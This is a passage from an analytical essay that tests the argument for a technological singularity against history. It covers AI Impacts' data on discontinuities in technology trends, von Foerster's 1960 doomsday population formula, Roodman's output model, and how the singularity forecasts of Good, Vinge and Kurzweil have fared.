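A proponent can reply that even if there has always been a limit to how far ahead people can foresee, the length of that horizon matters. If companies could once plan their technology twenty years ahead and can now plan only two, something has probably changed. Suppose a plan stays useful until technology has doubled. Then a sudden drop in the horizon from twenty years to two is evidence that technology now doubles every two years instead of every twenty, a tenfold increase in its growth rate.

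This is a good reply, but a shorter horizon has other possible causes. In the weather example, the horizon halves if errors start to double every day instead of every two days. It also halves if the forecaster's instruments get ten times worse, even though the weather behaves as it did before.

| | Error after 1 day | Error after 4 days | Error passes 10 percent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.14% | 0.4% | 13.3 days |
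| Starting error ten times larger | 1.4% | 4% | 6.6 days |
| Error doubles twice as fast | 0.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 days |

Short-range forecasts distinguish the last two rows, but the length of the horizon does not. With worse instruments, even tomorrow's forecast is ten times less accurate, whereas with faster-growing errors, tomorrow's forecast is nearly as good as before and later ones get worse quickly.

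Something similar could easily happen with AI. If a company published less about its research, outsiders would find its next model harder to predict, even if the research went no faster. Forecasters who used to answer questions only about next year's chips might also start answering questions about jobs and politics, which would make the average forecast worse. So the comparison should keep the kinds of forecaster, the kinds of question, the standard of accuracy and the access to information the same.

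Even then, the errors may be growing faster for another reason. In a political crisis, one person's decision can send events in very different directions, as with Maxwell's boulder, so forecasts fail even though technology is advancing at its usual pace. People with a good measure of the technology can check whether it has started to grow faster. A shortening horizon is most useful when they have no such measure, but that is also when other causes are hardest to rule out.

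The shortening of the forecast horizon is also evidence only if it has already happened. Vinge expected forecasts to fail because he expected superhuman machines, so he couldn't use that future failure as separate evidence that the machines would come. Even if the horizon has shortened from twenty years to two, that supports a change of rate, not a jump or an infinity. People could still forecast two years ahead, and the horizon may stay there. It would shrink to nothing only if growth kept speeding up, which depends on the strength of the feedback.

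### Jumps in the historical record

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology to find out how often real jumps happen. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the price of books. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the old rate it represented, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been gaining 2 points a year, a new value of 800 would represent 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

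The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, which came from 63 events. Many of these were in trends so irregular or poorly recorded that a large departure wasn't very surprising. Only ten events caused jumps of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them and suggests reasons for most:

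| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Unclear |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 | Its designer thought a giant ship would be a good idea |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A new cable worked after the first had failed |
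| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 | The German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 | Planes finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of the longest span | Over 100 | New theory of bridge design, very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 | New physics, huge spending |
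| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | A missile has to be very fast to go that far |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 | New kind of material |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one jump of this kind. That share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain them. They describe their results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 apparent big discontinuities in a different sample of 50 technologies. Its rough guess is that four of the 12, or 8 percent of the sample, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and even that may be too high.

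Counting in years also makes jumps look larger where earlier progress was slow. A gain of 200 points is a hundred years of progress if the measure had been rising by 2 points a year, but only ten if by 20. The choice of measure matters even more. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable was two thousand years ahead of the trend for a short message but no improvement for a long one.

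Whether a development looks like a break also depends on the expected curve. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which fits the record of British warships surprisingly well. That curve went to infinity in the late 1860s. But the *Great Eastern* lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

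### Which of the jumps could people foresee?

Several of the ten jumps did not come as surprises, though most should have if unpredictability were a good sign of a coming break. Engineers published plans for one of them, a bridge, long before it opened. A first attempt to lay a transatlantic cable failed in 1857, so the goal was publicly known before a cable worked. In 1919, several teams were preparing to fly the Atlantic for a prize from the *Daily Mail* newspaper.

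The intercontinental missile is the best example, because a forecaster could have predicted the jump from trends alone. Rockets were improving steadily, and faster than planes, but they couldn't cross an ocean until they had the range. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it has to reach about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of a plane in the 1950s. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have known that the speed record for crossing an ocean would jump as soon as a rocket could go far enough.

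Nuclear weapons surprised most people, but not the physicists who had spent years building them in secret. Superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a clearer example of a surprise to experts. The accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or minus 243°C. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later they found another that did so above 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year. The forecast failed, the record jumped and the rate of progress changed within about two years.

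A discovery can also be a surprise without causing a jump in progress. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident in 1928, and doctors later used it to treat syphilis. AI Impacts looked for a sudden drop in American syphilis deaths and cases but found none equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. The previous drug seems to have been about as effective in patients who took it, though much more unpleasant.

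People also noticed some of these changes as they happened, contrary to Kelly's claim about transitions. For example, New York held a parade for the first transatlantic cable, which stopped working after about a month.

### How many followed a tool-making tool?

None of Grace's explanations for the ten large jumps mentions a new tool-making tool. The causes she suggests are mostly new physics or materials, unusual demand, ambitious individuals, and steady improvements that finally passed a threshold. Engineers did use machine tools for all the jumps from the *Great Eastern* on, but by then such tools had existed for at least half a century.

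Two cases come closest. The *Great Eastern* laid the second transatlantic cable, so one record-breaking machine helped to install another, but Grace doubts that the cable required such a large ship. Engineers had to build reactors and enrichment plants to make the material for the atomic bomb. Those were tools for making a tool, but engineers built them specifically for the bomb, so they were not an earlier invention that led to it.

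This is weak evidence against the tool-making argument. Grace's explanations are short, and she wasn't looking for tool-making tools. None of the trends tracks lathes, compilers or anything else used mainly to make tools. Also, step 2 predicts a lasting change in the rate of invention, which doesn't require a jump.

Changes in the rate of progress are therefore a fairer test. Grace counted 15 trends in which progress sharply changed speed at least once. In the cases she and AI Impacts describe, the speed-up usually came with a new method. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles per hour a year afterwards. The brightness of the most intense artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years, largely thanks to lasers. After the invention of the printing press, the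 number of books produced in western Europe began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, though there was no clear jump in the number itself. Jet engines don't help much in designing better jet engines, but the press did make it easier to spread knowledge about tools.

In 14 of the 15 trends, at least one change in the rate of progress coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow. That would fit dprkay's reading of Anthropic's benchmark scores, which has a jump at Claude Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards. The rule isn't reliable, though. Egyptian builders went from the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, to a pyramid of 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

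On average, large and clear jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in AI Impacts' trends, even though the researchers had picked those trends for their jumps. The rest came from smaller or less clear-cut advances. Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities of all kinds per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other measures. A break in history would have to show up in something much broader, such as the world's economic output. A machine that designs machines might cause one if it discovered new methods in many fields at about the same time. Judging how likely that is requires evidence about how well such a machine can invent, and being unable to foresee its inventions doesn't provide that evidence.

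## What can the argument predict, and how have its forecasts fared?

Several writers have used the idea of ever-faster progress to make dated forecasts, and a few of those dates have passed. Such forecasts are a harder test than a curve drawn through old data, because the writers committed to them before knowing the result.

### Friday the 13th

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

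Their reasoning resembles the tool-making argument. Most animals compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. The three fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The power is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. In the terms of the equation for technology, r is about 2.

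The formula typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7 percent, which is very good for data of this kind. The predicted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and fell near the middle of that range.

Demographers disliked the paper. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes a news report in *Science* on their objections. One was that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, which the formula required from 2025 onwards. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". It didn't:

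| Middle of the year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | no finite value | 8.3 |

(The actual figures are rounded United Nations estimates, except the last, which comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).)

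Accounts differ on when the population stopped following the formula. TechSpot says the formula tracked the population closely until the late 1970s. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who thinks its accuracy began to decline around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994.

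Much of the disagreement comes from confusing growth rates with totals. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, when the formula predicted 1.7 percent. Growth then slowed while the formula's rate kept rising, and the two rates crossed in the mid-1970s. By then the actual population was larger than the formula predicted, and the predicted total took almost twenty years to catch up. In 1994 the formula predicted growth of 3 percent a year, about twice the actual rate.

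The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. Moving the date to 2032, the end of the range, would still put today's population at about 33 billion.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold the population steady. By the paper's calculation, this would require halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster and his two co-authors never believed in their doomsday.

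They also expected technology to keep feeding people for at least three more generations, and so far it has, even as the population has nearly tripled. The loop broke because better technology stopped leading to more people. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) suggests that AI might repair it by letting companies turn money into researchers.

### What would Charlemagne have predicted?

Von Foerster and colleagues were confident in their doomsday forecast partly because they thought earlier rulers could have made it with the evidence available in their own times. They wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

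Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, use the same example as a warning. In their version, Charlemagne would have expected a singularity 300 years after his own time, and Napoleon 30 years after his. This appears to be a misreading, since the 1960 paper gives those figures as margins of error, without showing the calculation behind them.

The warning is still sound, and there is better evidence for it. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fitted curves to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. A gently accelerating curve fits the estimates up to about 1700 and goes to infinity in 3130. A much steeper one fits the period from 1700 to 2000 and goes to infinity in 2030. An observer in 1700, even with all of today's estimates up to that date, would therefore have predicted a date 1,100 years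 later than an observer in 2000. A forecast made in the reign of Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, would have been off by about ten times the margin given in the 1960 paper.

Yakovenko's curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of rising to infinity. The world's population seems to have passed that number already, although he fitted the curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations'.

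Bellina and colleagues also offer a reason to distrust such dates in general. They model invention as combining things that already exist, which is close to a mathematical version of the tool-making argument. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the parts more than quadruples the pairs. If a fixed share of combinations is useful, the number of inventions grows faster than exponentially.

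This model goes to infinity at a definite date only because it approximates time as continuous. If time moves in steps instead, the model still grows explosively but has a finite value at every date, much as Ord's loops do with a minimum generation time. The model also leaves out resource limits, so its date can't be used to estimate when those limits would slow growth.

Other records point to different dates: 2029 for the milestone lists of Modis and Kurzweil, 2027 for a similar Russian list, and 2005 for an earlier analysis of income per person. American patents point to no date. Their number has grown exponentially since about 1900, while the number of distinct technologies that examiners use to classify them grew only linearly until 1980. Patents are an imperfect count of inventions, but they are closer than population to what the tool-making argument is about.

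### Infinite output in 2047

Roodman made a more careful forecast of this type for Open Philanthropy in 2020. He used economic output because he thinks it is a better guide than population to how much a society can invent. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

He let growth depend on the size of the economy and added random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death. He then ran the model ten thousand times, starting from 2019. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. He calculated a 1 in 10^69 chance that output would never go to infinity.

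These figures depend on the model being right, and Roodman gives several reasons to doubt it. Output was surprisingly high by the model's standards in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been surprisingly low at all four data points since 1990. When he started the model in 10,000 BCE instead, half the simulated histories had reached infinity by 1527. He had hoped that adding randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but it didn't, and he concluded that a better description of the past "still predicts an impossible future". He takes the result as a sign that the system is unstable and that growth could explode or collapse, not as a forecast of when this will happen.

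The forecast remains open until 2063, but the world economy has so far grown more slowly than it implied. Roodman's fitted line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which implies growth of about 7 percent a year between 2019 and 2025. Actual growth was about 3 percent a year.

### The dates that proponents gave

The best-known proponents of a singularity predicted machines more often than infinities:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
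|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open, with no agreed test |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | A century of progress in 25 years | Due this year, but nobody can measure it |
| Kurzweil | AI at the human level by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | The singularity in 2045 | Open |

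Good's forecast is the only one that has clearly failed. He considered it more likely than not, so its failure is only mild evidence against his judgement.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the runaway might follow within days or months. His essay doesn't include a test for such intelligence, but he remarks that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If that combination counts, greater-than-human intelligence already existed in 1993. By Good's standard, it doesn't exist yet, since AI agents this year made little headway on open-ended research questions, and Vinge's forecast has four years left to run.

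He deserves credit for saying that a levelling off of hardware performance in the early 2000s would count against his argument. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly around then, but chips overall kept getting much more powerful.

Kurzweil claimed in January 2001 that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the next 25 years would bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate. That period ended in January 2026, but nobody can check whether the claim came true because it gives no unit for measuring progress. His claim of 20,000 years of progress in a century has the same problem. The 25-year figure also depends on counting every year at the rate reached by the end of its decade, which gives 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years. With smooth doubling, the total by January 2026 is only 67 years, and it doesn't reach 100 until the end of 2030. Kurzweil's essay also predicts that Moore's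 law will die by 2019, but people still disagree about whether slower doubling counts as death.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is the easiest of his unresolved forecasts to score. In 2002 he made a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges would mistake it for a person in conversation. The rules call for interviews lasting hours. A machine could pass and still be worse than people at much of their work, so a win for Kurzweil wouldn't show that AI had reached human level in general.

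Even a correct forecast would only weakly support the tool-making argument, because the predicted dates don't come from it. Vinge based his on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Kurzweil based his mainly on trends in computing power. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, that will support extrapolating those trends, but it won't show that better tools had been speeding up invention since the Stone Age or that a runaway would follow.

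### Forecasters who expected too little

Sceptics have a poor recent record too. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The public did worst, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

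Some forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent by the end of the year. By September it was 94 percent.

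This is a good reason to expect fast progress and to distrust any argument that depends on AI stalling soon. But forecasting errors can grow even if AI's growth rate stays constant. Suppose forecasters expect some measure of AI to double every year, and it doubles every six months instead. The true value is twice the forecast after one year, four times after two, and eight times after three. The errors keep getting larger, but the growth is exponential throughout, and exponential growth doesn't lead to a singularity.

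Eighteen months is also too short to tell one growth formula from another, and a benchmark that stops at 100 percent can't show a runaway at all. The leaders' slight optimism is informative here. If a runaway had begun, even bold forecasts should have started to look timid. (Leaders have inside information and products to sell, so this is only a hint.)

A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May gave much later dates for a broader milestone, when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that this happens within the century. The match with Roodman's date is a coincidence, since his model does not include occupations.

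Todd's results make it reasonable to move the panel's dates earlier, but they don't establish by how much. Todd scored forecasts of quantities that were already rising, whereas the panel's question depends on when the last occupation is automated, which could be long after the others. The same people could easily be too cautious about revenue and roughly right about that date.

### What two or three past cases can support

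Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow a singularity. He compared the singularity to the rise of humankind, and others have also compared it to the rise of farming and industry.

Two or three past transitions are too few to date the next one. Suppose the gaps between great transitions shrink by a constant factor, and that farming began in 10,000 BCE and industry around 1800. If the series starts with language, about 45,000 years ago, the next transition is due around the year 6000. If it starts with the first stone tools, 3.3 million years ago, the next transition was due in 1842. The choice of starting point shifts the date by more than 4,000 years, and the argument gives no basis for choosing one.

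The past cases can't be used to predict the size of the next change in growth either, as the wide range of guesses from Hanson's growth modes showed. They do suggest that growth would speed up, because farming and industry both raised the growth rate, and a machine that took over invention could plausibly do the same. But even this isn't certain, since the latest lasting change in population growth was a fall. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted on Slashdot, sees the doomsday formula as a warning against "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances".

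With a direction but no date, people can still decide in advance what to watch:

- **Generation time.** A runaway requires this to keep shrinking instead of settling at a minimum.
- **Progress without extra inputs.** Accelerating progress with a fixed number of staff and chips would mean that the loop sustains itself.
- **Jobs.** Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work, until true technological unemployment arrived. Mass unemployment of that kind hasn't appeared.
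- **World output.** Growth would have to rise well above 3 percent a year and stay there before a break in history showed up in the economy.
- **The weakest link.** For AI, the equivalent of richer people having fewer children would be better models that no longer brought in enough money to pay for more chips and research.

For each of these, the rate of change is a better guide than the level. In 1990 the world's population still appeared to fit the doomsday formula, although about fifteen years earlier its growth rate had fallen below what the formula required.
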